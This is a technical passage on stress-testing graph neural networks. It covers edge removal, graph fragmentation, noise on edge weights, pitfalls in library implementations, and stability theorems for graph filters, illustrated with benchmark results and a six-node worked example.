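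The paper also describes a fragment as the nodes *less than* k steps from the seed, which would delete every edge at k = 1. The results instead fit the definition in the steps above. On PATTERN, a dataset whose node features carry no useful information, the GCN still scored well above chance at k = 1, so the fragments must have contained edges. Anyone repeating the test should state which definition their code uses.

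The cut between dense groups uses the Laplacian matrix, D − A, where D here holds the degrees without self-loops.

1. Find the eigenvector that belongs to the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue. This is the Fiedler vector, and it assigns one number to each node.
2. Put the nodes with positive numbers in one group and those with negative numbers in the other.
3. Delete the edges between the groups.
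4. Repeat on the largest remaining part until it has fewer than 20 nodes, or stop after 200 rounds.

The method approximates the split that minimises the number of edges cut divided by the product of the two groups' sizes, so it favours balanced groups with few links between them. On the six-node graph, the Fiedler vector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), and the signs of its entries separate the two triangles. Cutting the bridge gives a ratio of 1/(3·3) = 0.11, compared with 2/(1·5) = 0.40 for cutting off node 1.

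Of the 49 datasets, 24 contain many separate graphs. Three of those have node-classification tasks and the rest have graph-classification tasks. The other 25 datasets are single large graphs with node-classification tasks, as in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Liu and colleagues found all 25 insensitive to every structural change they tried. Deleting all the edges lowered the GCN's score most on Flickr, a network of images, where it still reached 92% of its original score. With fragments of k = 3, the GCN kept an average of 99% of its original score, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

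The Fiedler cut and the fully connected graph need too much computation on large graphs, so neither was run on these 25 datasets. The finding is therefore based on deleting all the edges, rewiring the edges, and k-hop fragmentation.

Other models gave similar results. Across all the alterations, the profiles of six GNNs, including a two-layer GIN, had pairwise correlations above 0.9. Liu and colleagues point out that the same five-layer GCN design did depend on distant structure in some molecule datasets, so it can use distant information when doing so helps. If it were poor at this, any dataset would look as if it didn't need distant information.

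### Why the citation networks look so robust

Kipf and Welling's GCN gained about 26 points of accuracy from Cora's edges, which seems to contradict these results. Several differences between the studies help explain the discrepancy.

Liu and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random member of a class higher for that class than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so even a model reduced to guessing would keep at least half of its original score. If a model's AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.83, it keeps 92% of its score but only 82% of its advantage over guessing. A model can also have a high AUROC and still often give the wrong class the highest score, so accuracy can fall much further than AUROC.

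The number of labels probably matters more. Liu and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation for datasets with no standard split, including all the citation networks in the study, whereas Kipf and Welling used 20 labels per class. Cross-validation normally leaves most nodes for training. With that many labels, a network can learn from the words alone what it would otherwise need neighbours to learn. On PubMed with many labels, an MLP came within about a point of a GCN.

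The citation graphs were also different. Liu and colleagues used the CitationFull collection, in which Cora has 19,793 papers in 70 classes and CiteSeer has 4,230 papers. Their 25 datasets did not include the usual 2,708-paper Cora. Because they trained on the altered graphs, their results don't apply to a model whose graph degrades after training.

High accuracy on fragmented versions of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed alone does not show that a model can cope with fragmentation in general. With many labels, an MLP, which ignores edges, would be nearly as accurate. With few labels, edges matter, but mostly because they connect nearby papers, and a two-layer GNN cannot use papers more than two edges away.

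In *Towards a Taxonomy of Graph Learning Datasets*, an earlier version of the study, Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2021) found that a GCN scored higher without edges on networks of university web pages, actors and Twitch streamers. They also reported that on Flickr every fragmentation did as much harm as deleting all the edges, and interpreted this as dependence on long-range links. The evidence for long-range dependence is modest, because it comes from one dataset and the total loss there was only 8% in the 2022 study.

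### Node-classification datasets that need their edges

Results on the three node-classification datasets with many graphs were very different from those on the 25 single graphs. Liu and colleagues reported the GCN's AUROC after fragmentation, averaged over ten random choices of seed nodes.

| Dataset | Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | Find the nodes of a hidden subgraph | 0.769 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
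| CLUSTER | Sort nodes into six groups, given one labelled node per group | 0.637 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| PPI | Predict the functions of proteins from their interactions | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.720 |

PATTERN and CLUSTER are synthetic datasets designed so that node labels can be inferred from the edges. Their graphs are so dense that almost every node is within two steps of a seed, so fragmentation at k = 2 changes almost nothing. These datasets are good for testing the loss of neighbours but poor for testing the loss of distant nodes.

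PPI consists of 24 protein interaction networks, one per tissue, with an average of 2,373 proteins each. The score on PPI keeps rising as the fragments grow, which could mean that distant proteins carry useful information. But making larger fragments also means cutting fewer edges, so the score could be rising because more proteins keep all their direct neighbours. Telling these explanations apart would require the receptive-field measurement or a comparison with randomly deleting the same number of edges. PPI is still the best real dataset in the study for testing how fragmentation affects node classification.

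More recent work offers better ways to check a dataset, but mostly for classifying whole graphs. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland et al., 2025) removes all of a dataset's edges, adds every possible edge, or replaces the edges with random ones, and retunes the model for each version. It then uses a statistical test to compare the full distributions of scores across random starts, rather than two averages. If the scores on the original and edgeless versions are indistinguishable, that is evidence that the edges add nothing the features don't already provide. The experiments cover graph classification, but the procedure would work for nodes too. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026) also studies whole-graph tasks, and finds that simple models often match GNNs.

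*Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* replaces node features with random noise to measure what the true edges contribute on their own. On five datasets, both this GNN and an MLP without edges scored respectably, which shows that edges and features each carried information about the labels. But a GNN with the true features and random edges did far better than one with the true edges and noise for features. Removing informative edges can therefore reduce performance only slightly, because the features contain much of the same information.

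### Classifying nodes from fragments

Liu and colleagues broke up graphs to study datasets. *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh, 2026) instead introduced a benchmark, LoGraB, that treats fragments as the normal way in which data arrives, for example when several organisations each hold part of a network. LoGraB divides a graph into overlapping patches in one of three ways: a patch can contain every node within d steps of a chosen node, a cluster of closely linked nodes plus their immediate neighbours outside it, or the surroundings of a random seed. The model has to label nodes using only the patch in which they appear.

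The following accuracies are for patches generated around 60% of the nodes.

| Dataset and patches | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | Graphormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, radius 1 | 88.2% | 93.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Cora, radius 2 | 96.1% | 99.5% | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| CiteSeer, radius 1 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| CiteSeer, clusters | 73.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 64.6% |

Graphormer is a graph transformer, a network in which each node can use information from every other node in its input, not only its neighbours. Increasing the patch radius from 1 to 2 raised its accuracy on Cora from 93.2% to 99.9%. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues conclude that how far a local view extends matters more than its quality.

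These scores are suspiciously high for models that see only fragments of Cora, since a classifier with access to the whole graph scored 81.4% in the same paper. The likely reason is that the same papers appear in both training and test data. The benchmark assigns 60% of the patches to training and 20% to testing, but the patches overlap. Suppose a paper has four neighbours, each of which also has four. At radius 1, it belongs to the patches centred on itself and on its neighbours. If it appears in one test patch, the chance that at least one of the other four possible patches is in the training set is 1 − 0.64⁴, or 83%. At radius 2, there are 16 other possible patches, and the chance is 99.9%. If training uses the labels of all the papers in a patch, a model could score almost perfectly by memorising each paper's words and label.

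The results for clusters support this explanation. Clusters overlap only at their boundaries, so far fewer papers appear twice, while most papers keep all their neighbours. If reach were the main factor, accuracy should be at least as high as at radius 1, but on CiteSeer it was 10 points lower for GCN and 24 points lower for Graphormer. GCN's 73.5% is close to the 70.3% that Kipf and Welling reported on the whole graph, although the splits differ. The cluster results are therefore a better guide to how much fragmentation lowers accuracy, and the jump from 93.2% to 99.9% is weak evidence about reach. A fair test would not score any node that appears in a training patch.

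LoGraB also has a noise setting. For each patch, the benchmark computes the first eigenvectors of the Laplacian, adds Gaussian noise to their entries and gives them to the model as extra node features. The edges in the patch and their weights stay the same, so this setting doesn't test how well a GCN performs when the weights in its adjacency matrix are wrong. Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered GCN's accuracy on Cora from 88.2% to 88.1%, which shows that the GCN hardly relied on the extra features.

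## Adding noise to edge weights

Adding noise to edge weights keeps every edge in place, so a node still receives information from all its neighbours, but in the wrong proportions. The graph can't split into disconnected parts unless the noise pushes some weights to zero. The test needs a formula for the noise, and each formula simulates a different fault in the data.

### Choosing a noise model

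In the formulas below, w is an edge's true weight, w′ is the weight the network receives, and z is drawn separately for each edge from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Noise model | New weight | Realistic when |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | w′ = w + σz | errors have the same size on weak and strong edges |
| Multiplicative | w′ = w · exp(σz − σ²/2) | errors grow with the weight, as with traffic volumes or payment amounts |
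| Rescaling of chosen edges | w′ = c · w on a stated set of edges | one sensor is miscalibrated, or some records use the wrong unit |
| Shuffling | each edge receives the weight of another edge, drawn at random | records are attached to the wrong pairs |

On Cora, where every weight is 1, additive and multiplicative noise have nearly the same effect when σ is small. They differ more when weights vary. Additive noise with σ = 1 can cancel an edge of weight 1 but barely changes an edge of weight 20, while multiplicative noise changes both by the same percentage. The exponential in the multiplicative noise keeps every weight positive, and its −σ²/2 term keeps the average weight unchanged. Without that term, σ = 1 would raise the average weight by 65%.

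A tester can often estimate σ from the data. In Ruiz and colleagues' film recommender, each weight is an estimated correlation r, with a standard error of roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 1) for n customers who rated both films. With 100 customers, the standard error is 0.10 for a true correlation of 0, 0.075 for 0.5 and 0.02 for 0.9. Using one σ for all edges would therefore add far too much noise to the strongest ones.

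Many weights are counts, such as the number of papers two people wrote together. For these, a model in which each recorded event goes missing with probability p, the fifth model here, is often more realistic. An edge of weight 1 then disappears with probability p, as in random edge removal, while an edge of weight 20 almost always survives with a somewhat lower weight.

Shuffling works best as a control because it keeps the edges and the full set of weights and changes only which edge has which weight. If accuracy doesn't fall after shuffling, it didn't depend on which edges had the larger weights, so stability under milder noise doesn't show that the network is robust. Setting every weight to 1 and retraining gives a second control, like the no-edge control for edge removal. If all the weights are already equal, neither control changes anything.

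Comparing a weight test with a removal test also requires matching their strengths. Removing a share p of edges of weight 1 changes those weights by 1 and the rest by 0, so the average squared change per edge is p. Gaussian noise has an average squared change of σ². Removing 10% of edges corresponds to σ = √0.1, or about 0.32, and removing half corresponds to about 0.71. A model that withstands noise of σ = 0.1 but performs worse after losing 10% of its edges may have faced a disturbance ten times smaller in squared terms in the noise test. The match is rough because removal also lowers the average weight. He and colleagues did not report either strength for RW-NSGCN, so their two attacks cannot be compared this way.

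### One changed weight in a GCN

In the six-node graph, two triangles with features +1 and −1 share a bridge between nodes 3 and 4. Give the bridge weight w and leave the other edges at 1. Nodes 3 and 4 now have degree 3 + w, counting self-loops, and the bridge's coefficient is w/(3 + w). Node 3's one-step output is

2/√(3(3 + w)) + (1 − w)/(3 + w)

The first term comes from nodes 1 and 2. The second combines node 3's own feature with node 4's opposite one.

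| Bridge weight | Bridge coefficient | Node 3's output | Output if degrees ignore the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.827 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.316 | 0.327 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.625 | −0.092 | −0.423 |
| 10 | 0.769 | −0.372 | −1.673 |

At w = 0 the output is 1.000, the same as when the bridge was deleted, so in a GCN removing an edge is the same as lowering its weight to 0. Tripling the weight from 1 to 3 only doubles the bridge's coefficient, because the degrees at both ends rise from 4 to 6. The higher degrees also lower the coefficients of node 3's helpful neighbours from 0.289 to 0.236, and that of its self-loop from 0.250 to 0.167. Node 3 is misclassified once the bridge weight exceeds about 4.07, but the output never falls below −1, however large the weight.

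Normalisation reduces the effect of an error much more when all edges share it. Suppose every edge weight in the graph is multiplied by c, as if someone had recorded kilometres as miles. GCN fixes the self-loop weight at 1, so c doesn't cancel out of the coefficients as it would if the self-loops were scaled too. The larger c is, the less a node's own feature counts. Doubling all the weights changes node 3's output only from 0.577 to 0.533, and halving them changes it to 0.647. As c becomes very large, the output approaches 0.483.

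Independent noise on all seven edges has an intermediate effect. Combining the output's sensitivities to each weight gives a standard deviation of about 0.39σ for small σ. At σ = 0.1 this is 0.04, compared with a margin of 0.577, so the prediction is safe. Most of the variation comes from the bridge. In general, independent errors on many edges partly cancel, and a node is most at risk when one misleading neighbour's weight is far too high.

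### Layers that use weights differently, or not at all

The last column of the table is the result when the layer multiplies each neighbour by its weight but divides by the number of edges. This is the default in DGL, another widely used graph library, and according to its documentation it is not equivalent to the weighted formula in Kipf and Welling's paper. A weight of 0 is not the same as a deleted edge here, because the edge still counts towards the degrees, so node 3 gets 0.827 instead of 1.000. The output is also unbounded. Doubling all the weights except the self-loops moves it from 0.577 to 0.905, while the standard GCN's output barely changes. To get the standard formula, a tester has to pass the weights through DGL's separate normalising function and switch off the layer's own normalisation.

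The same noise on the same graph can give quite different curves in two libraries, so a report should name the layer and its settings.

The standard GAT formula has no term for edge weights. The implementation in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gat_conv* uses them only if the user sets `edge_dim`, the number of features per edge. If a tester passes weights without setting `edge_dim`, the code ignores them without warning, and the model will appear stable under any amount of noise.

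With the option on, the layer multiplies the edge's features by learned parameters, adds the result to the attention score and then applies the softmax. The softmax gives every neighbour a positive share, so an edge weight of 0 doesn't remove the neighbour. By default, the self-loop's edge feature is the average over the node's incoming edges, so noise on any of them also changes how much the node attends to itself.

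### Where implementations go wrong

Adding Gaussian noise to every entry of the adjacency matrix is a mistake, because the test then mostly measures the effect of false edges. On Cora, each paper has about 2,700 non-neighbours. With σ = 0.1, the noise in a paper's degree has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2,707, or 5.2, while the true degree with its self-loop averages only 4.9. Clipping negative entries to zero makes this worse, because about half the non-edges become weak edges, which together add a weight of about 108 per paper, against 3.9 from real citations. Noise restricted to existing edges would change a typical paper's degree by about 0.2.

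If the code draws noise separately for the two stored entries of an undirected edge, node i receives from j with one weight and j receives from i with another. Averaging the two entries restores the symmetry but also divides the noise's standard deviation by √2, so a test described as σ = 0.1 used about 0.07. Drawing the noise once per undirected edge and copying it to both entries is simpler.

A negative weight makes the layer subtract a neighbour's features. It also lowers the degree, and GCN divides by the square root of the degree. If the toy graph's bridge had weight −2.9, nodes 3 and 4 would have degree 0.1 and node 3's output would jump to about 43. With a weight below −3, the degree would be negative and have no real square root. PyTorch Geometric replaces the infinite values produced by a zero degree, but not the NaN ("not a number") values produced by a negative degree.

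A few invalid values can spoil many predictions, because any sum that includes one is also invalid. On a graph with weights of 1 and noise of σ = 1, the degree turns negative for about 2.3% of nodes with one neighbour and 0.6% of nodes with four. In a two-layer GCN, each such node makes the output invalid for every node within two steps. If 1% of nodes have negative degrees, a node with 20 others within two steps has about a 19% chance of an invalid output. Code that picks the class with the highest score may still return a class, and the resulting drop in accuracy looks like sensitivity to noise.

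DGL's normalising function is stricter and stops with an error if any weight is zero or negative. A tester who clips weights at zero has to delete the zero-weight edges from the edge list before calling it.

Some edge weights are negative before any noise is added, since two films' ratings can be negatively correlated. Clipping negative weights to zero would discard that information before the test begins, so the tester first has to decide how the clean model should treat them.

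Clipping noisy weights at zero prevents negative degrees, but it raises the average weight and effectively removes the edges that are clipped, so the weight test becomes partly a removal test. The table applies to edges of weight 1 with additive Gaussian noise.

| σ | Edges set to 0 | Number on Cora | Mean weight after clipping | Mean weight after taking absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
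| 0.5 | 2.3% | 120 | 1.004 | 1.008 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 837 | 1.083 | 1.167 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 1,628 | 1.396 | 1.791 |

Taking absolute values avoids removing edges but raises the mean weight by exactly twice as much as clipping negative weights to zero. In a GCN, the removed edges matter more than the higher mean, which has little effect because normalisation cancels most of a uniform rise. At σ = 1, a tester who clips should run a second test that deletes the same 837 edges and leaves the others at 1. The difference between the two results is the effect of the wrong weights. Multiplicative noise avoids both the removed edges and the higher mean.

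As in a removal test, the layer must recompute S with the new degrees, so PyTorch Geometric's caching option has to stay off. Adding noise to S itself is also a mistake, because it skips the normalisation. Kohli and Sikdar's *PEANUT* (2026) shows how much this step matters. Its attack adds new nodes with weighted edges instead of altering existing weights, and small changes did far more damage when they were made directly to the normalised matrix.

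A run that avoids these mistakes has six steps.

1. List each undirected edge once and draw one noise value for it.
2. Compute the new weight and apply a stated rule to results at or below zero.
3. Copy the weight to both directions, leaving non-edges at 0 and self-loops at 1.
4. Pass the raw weights to the layer, with caching off, so that it recomputes the degrees.
5. Check the outputs for invalid values before computing accuracy.
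6. Report the share of edges that ended at zero, and the mean and standard deviation of the actual changes, alongside σ.

Two quick checks catch several errors. Setting every edge weight to 0 should give a GCN exactly the same outputs as deleting every edge, and adding noise with a very large σ should change the outputs of any model that is supposed to use weights.

### Gaussian noise at a set signal-to-noise ratio

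Ioannidis and Giannakis (2019) ran an early test of noisy weights in *Edge Dithering for Robust Adaptive Graph Convolutional Networks*. They used the ionosphere dataset, which has 351 radar readings with 34 features each and two classes, and labelled 50 readings. The data comes without a graph, so they built two, linking each reading to its 5 most similar readings in one and its 10 most similar in the other, and gave their network, AGCN, both at once. They then added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the adjacency matrices at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, and in a separate test added it to the features.

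A signal-to-noise ratio in decibels converts to a standard deviation as

σ² = (mean squared weight) / 10^(SNR/10)

If noise is added only to edges of weight 1, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels means σ = 0.1 and 0 decibels means σ = 1. These values change if the signal power is averaged over the whole adjacency matrix. When each of 351 readings is linked to 5 others, 98.6% of the entries are zero, so 0 decibels means σ = 0.12. The formula in the paper adds a noise matrix to the whole adjacency matrix. If the code did the same, nearly all the noise fell on pairs of readings with no edge, and the test mainly measured the effect of false edges rather than errors in the weights of real ones.

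Ioannidis and Giannakis concluded that combining several nearest-neighbour graphs makes the network more robust. They plotted accuracy only for versions of their own network, AGCN, though one of their stated aims was to compare it with GCN under noisy edge weights. They also appear to have run no unweighted or feature-only control, and because the graph was computed from the network's own input features, the edges may have added little. AGCN also sums over neighbours without dividing by degree, so its response to noise would not carry over to a standard GCN. The experiment is useful mainly as a precedent for stating noise as a ratio, which lets readers compare graphs whose weights have different scales.

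### Explanation-ranked edges in GCN and GAT

In *Beyond Spectral Graph Theory*, another bachelor's thesis from Delft, Arike (2024) applied edge removal and weight changes to the same kind of edge groups. Arike trained two-layer GCN and GAT models and ran two explanation methods, GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients, on every node's prediction. GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. Integrated Gradients raises all edge weights from zero to their full value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way.

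Arike then counted how many nodes' explanations included each edge, sorted the edges by that count into ten equal groups, and perturbed a random half of one group at a time, which is 5% of all edges. Each group had ten random draws. The score was the relative change in the model's raw outputs,

Δy = √(Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²)

where y is an output on the original graph and ŷ the same output on the altered one. This measures output stability. The thesis doesn't report how many predicted labels changed.

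Surprisingly, removing edges that appeared in many explanations changed the outputs less than removing edges that appeared in few. Removing nodes gave the opposite pattern, as expected. The trends were statistically significant in all 16 combinations of model, explainer, dataset and setting for node removal, and in 7 of 16 for edge removal.

For the weight test, Arike built a weighted graph from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The graph has 4,057 authors in four classes and 3,528 edges, each weighted by the number of papers the two authors wrote together. Arike replaced the weight w of each chosen edge with the absolute value of a uniform draw between w − 10 and w + 10, then rescaled the changed weights so that their norm (the square root of the sum of squares) matched its old value.

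This is much harsher than measurement error. For weights up to 10, the average of the draw before rescaling is 5 + w²/20, which is 5.05 for authors with one joint paper and 5.45 for authors with three. The procedure therefore comes close to replacing the weights with unrelated random numbers. Rescaling limits the change, so if all the chosen edges had weight 1, their new weights would range from 0 to about 1.9. Rescaling also helps explain why Arike found the same pattern across groups when using other noise sizes.

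Adding noise to edge weights changed the GCN's outputs, and the pattern resembled the one for edge removal, where frequently explained edges mattered less. The evidence for a trend is weak because only 2 of 8 trends were significant, both for GCN with the lower threshold for including an edge in an explanation, and the results changed markedly with that threshold. Arike suggests that straight lines fit the data badly because some curves are L-shaped. A rank correlation would test this explanation, since it doesn't assume a straight line.

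Arike first suspected that removing rarely explained edges isolates nodes with few neighbours, but dropped this explanation partly because changing edge weights isolates no nodes and still produced a similar pattern. Arike prefers the explanation that fragmentation cuts off the flow of information between sparse regions, while weight changes only weaken this flow. The number of disconnected parts closely tracked the change in outputs.

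Low degree could explain both results without any isolation, though. If two authors have only each other as coauthors, the edge between them has a GCN coefficient of 1/2, which falls to 0.17 when the edge's weight falls from 1 to 0.2. Among authors who all have ten coauthors, the same change moves the coefficient from 0.09 to 0.02, a shift about a fifth as large. The first edge can also appear in at most two explanations, because the pair has no other connections, whereas an edge near a hub can appear in dozens. Counting explanations therefore tends to rank edges with small coefficients highest. Brown's thesis also found that single deletions change outputs more at nodes with few neighbours. Arike found that the pattern survived a ban on deletions that isolate a node, but that ban still allows deletions that take a node from two neighbours to one.

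The weight changes had almost no effect on the GAT, as one would expect if the layer never received the weights. This doesn't fully explain why GAT scored 81.49% with weights and 81.12% without, or why its outputs varied enough for Arike to fit trends. Perhaps the code did supply the weights as edge features and the network learned to give them little influence, or perhaps random variation between runs caused the differences. Neither possibility is evidence that attention corrects wrong weights.

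Using the edge weights raised GCN's accuracy from 80.72% to 81.12%, a gain of at most 16 correctly classified authors. A network trained without the weights would do almost as well, so accuracy on this graph is a poor measure of the harm done by wrong weights.

### Graphs with measured weights

Studies that alter measured weights and then score node classification are very scarce. Recent work on weighted graphs mostly tests something nearby.

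Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Graph Structure Learning with Attention Denoising for Node Classification*, come closest. Three of their graphs link vessels that came within 1.11 kilometres of each other during a month, weighted by the number of encounters, and the task is to predict each vessel's home county. A fourth links films that users rated one after the other. Their method, EWGSL, multiplies each GAT attention score by the edge's share of the node's total weight:

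ρ_ij = w_ij / Σ_k w_ik

Each node's self-loop gets the largest weight among the node's edges, which worked better than using the smallest or average weight. Because the self-loop scales with the other weights, multiplying all edge weights by a constant has no effect, whereas in GCN it changes the self-loop's influence.

On the first vessel graph, EWGSL reached 81.5% accuracy and a GAT without weights reached 59.3%. EWGSL also drops weak neighbours and uses an extra training objective, so the difference can't be attributed to the weights alone. The scores should also be read with some caution, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy and micro-F1 values that differ by 15.7 points for EWGSL on the film graph. The two measures are equal by definition when every node has one label and the model predicts one.

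The noise test for EWGSL adds 5%, 10% or 15% random edges to the film graph and leaves the existing weights unchanged, so it measures tolerance of false edges. With 15% added, EWGSL's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4% and GAT's from 33.7% to 31.0%, almost the same loss in percentage points.

Brain networks seem a poor test case for weight noise, even though each weight is an estimated connection strength. *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026) treats prediction from such estimates as a measurement-error problem, and cites earlier work in which accuracy on the NeuroGraph brain benchmarks stayed the same even with every edge removed. If removing the edges doesn't change accuracy, perturbing their weights can hardly be informative. The graph in these pipelines usually comes from thresholding the same connectivity matrix that supplies the node features, so an error in a brain scan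 would corrupt both. A test that adds noise to the edges but keeps the features clean would therefore simulate a fault that cannot occur. The ionosphere graph has the same problem.

In traffic forecasting, robustness studies usually alter the sensors' readings. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) does the same, limiting the attacker to a few sensors, and its model predicts traffic values instead of classes. One of its warnings still applies here: large errors at a few target sensors barely change the network-wide error. A test that rescales the weights of a handful of edges should therefore report accuracy on the nodes near them. *IGA-LWP* (2026) changes only link weights, but its models predict the weights of other links. The Bitcoin transaction experiment described earlier deleted links and left payment weights unchanged.

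The vessel graphs would suit a proper test. The first has 767 vessels and 130,153 edges, or about 340 neighbours per vessel, so the presence of an edge is not very informative, and the number of encounters probably carries much of the information. A tester could train a weighted GCN and measure its accuracy with the true counts, with shuffled counts, and with 10%, 30% or 50% of encounters missing at random. Missing encounters are a plausible fault because the counts depend on tracking equipment that can fail. The tester could then train a second GCN with all weights set to 1. If the GCN with true counts clearly outperformed the unweighted one, the gap would show how much accuracy the model could lose to noise on the weights.

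## Predicting how far the outputs will move

Removing edges or adding noise to their weights changes the matrix S, so a frozen network produces different outputs from the same features. Several theorems on output stability, meaning how little the outputs move, bound this difference in advance. A tester can use them to find the edges that a model's outputs depend on most. None of them uses the nodes' labels, so drawing conclusions about accuracy takes a further argument.

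### Graph filters and their frequency response

The theorems describe a layer as a graph filter, a polynomial in S:

H(S) = h₀I + h₁S + h₂S² + …

S can be any symmetric matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 0 wherever the graph has no edge, such as A or the normalised matrix in GCN. Multiplying a feature by S mixes each node's value with its neighbours' values, and multiplying by S² reaches nodes two steps away. Training sets the coefficients h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, which stay fixed when the graph changes. A GCN layer with one input and one output feature is the filter h₁S followed by a nonlinearity.

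A symmetric matrix with N rows has N perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches. The stretch factor for the eigenvector v_i is its eigenvalue λ_i. Any list of node features is a sum of pieces along these eigenvectors, and the filter multiplies the piece along v_i by

h(λ_i) = h₀ + h₁λ_i + h₂λ_i² + …

The function h is the filter's frequency response. Its shape depends only on the learned numbers, while the graph determines the eigenvectors and the points λ_i at which h is evaluated.

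In the six-node graph of two triangles and a bridge, S has eigenvalues 1, 0.860, 0.167, 0, 0 and −0.194. The features are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and 97% of their squared length lies along the eigenvector for 0.860. Removing the bridge raises that eigenvalue to 1. The filter S therefore multiplies this component of the features by 0.86 before the removal and by 1 afterwards, while S¹⁰ multiplies it by 0.22 before and 1 afterwards. The same deletion changes the output much more when the frequency response h is steep, so the theorems all restrict how steep h can be.

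### The theorems of Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, considered two ways of measuring the change from S to an altered matrix Ŝ. The absolute model writes Ŝ = S + E. The relative model writes Ŝ = S + ES + SE, which ties the size of each change to the weights around it. Both models assume that ‖E‖, the operator norm of E, is at most ε. The theorems then bound the filter's change in the form

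‖H(S) − H(Ŝ)‖ ≤ Δ · ε + O(ε²)

The left side is the most the output can move for any feature vector of length 1. The last term shrinks with the square of ε, so the bound is informative only for small changes. The bound also requires every filter to satisfy |h(λ)| ≤ 1.

| Change | Condition on the frequency response | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | \|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)\| ≤ C \|λ₂ − λ₁\| (Lipschitz) | C(1 + δ√N) |
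| Relative | \|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)\| ≤ C \|λ₂ − λ₁\| / (\|λ₁ + λ₂\| / 2) (integral Lipschitz) | 2C(1 + δ√N) |
| Relative, with E/‖E‖ within ε of I or −I | integral Lipschitz | 2C |

C limits how steep the response is, and N is the number of nodes. δ = (‖U − V‖ + 1)² − 1 measures how much the eigenvectors of E, the columns of U, differ from those of S, the columns of V. The condition in the last row means that all edge weights grow, or all shrink, by nearly the same proportion. Gama and colleagues compute the norms after renumbering the altered graph's nodes to make the difference as small as possible. A stress test can skip this step because every node keeps its number.

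The integral Lipschitz condition implies |λh′(λ)| ≤ C, so a filter's response must flatten at large eigenvalues. Scaling every entry of S by 1 + ε moves each eigenvalue λ to (1 + ε)λ. The largest eigenvalues move farthest, so a filter that was steep there would give a very different output after a tiny change. A filter that is flat there cannot tell some patterns apart, though the nonlinearities recover part of this ability. Large eigenvalues are barely a problem for a plain GCN, because the eigenvalues of its S lie between −1 and 1. Its response is the straight line h₁λ, which satisfies both the Lipschitz and integral Lipschitz conditions with C = |h₁|.

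Edge removal fits the absolute model better than the relative one. If E is diagonal with entries e_i, the relative model multiplies the weight between nodes i and j by 1 + e_i + e_j. Deleting that edge requires e_i + e_j = −1, which is a large change and would also rescale the other edges at one or both nodes. The relative model is better suited to miscalibrated weights.

### Why the proofs work

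The proof for absolute changes starts by expanding a power of the altered matrix and keeping only the terms with a single E:

(S + E)^k ≈ S^k + Σ_r S^r E S^(k−r−1), with r running from 0 to k − 1

When the expression is applied to an eigenvector v_i, the powers of S on the right become powers of λ_i. Gama and colleagues split E v_i into two parts. One part is m_i v_i, which is what E v_i would be if E had the same eigenvectors as S. The factor m_i is at most ε. Summing over k turns this part into m_i h′(λ_i) v_i, and the slope h′ is at most C, so it contributes at most Cε.

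The other part comes from the mismatch between the two sets of eigenvectors and has size at most δε. It mixes different eigenvectors, so the sum over k produces difference quotients, (h(λ_i) − h(λ_j)) / (λ_i − λ_j), which are again at most C. Adding the contributions of N eigenvectors multiplies the bound by √N, giving Cδ√N ε. The relative version replaces E with two terms, ES and SE, which doubles the constant. Their extra factor of S turns the slope into λh′(λ), which the integral Lipschitz condition bounds.

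The factor δ√N makes the bound very loose. Gama and colleagues note that δ never exceeds 8, but on Cora, where N = 2,708, that still allows Δ to reach 417C. The one-step filter h₁S doesn't need this factor, because H(S) − H(Ŝ) equals h₁(S − Ŝ), whose norm is |h₁|‖E‖.

### Several layers

A layer's output error has two sources: the layer's own filter has changed, and its input already carries an error from the layer before. If the filters never amplify (|h| ≤ 1) and the nonlinearity never increases a difference, as with ReLU, the errors simply add up from layer to layer. For a network with L layers, F features in each hidden layer, and one input and one output feature, Gama and colleagues obtain

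‖Φ(S) − Φ(Ŝ)‖ ≤ Δ · L · F^(L−1) · ε + O(ε²)

Here Φ is the whole network and Δ is the constant for its filters. With two layers and Kipf and Welling's 16 hidden features, the multiplier is 2 × 16 = 32. With three layers and 64 features, it is 12,288. In a GCN, the condition |h| ≤ 1 also requires every learned parameter to lie between −1 and 1, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna, 2019) gives the bound for one feature per layer, which grows only in proportion to L.

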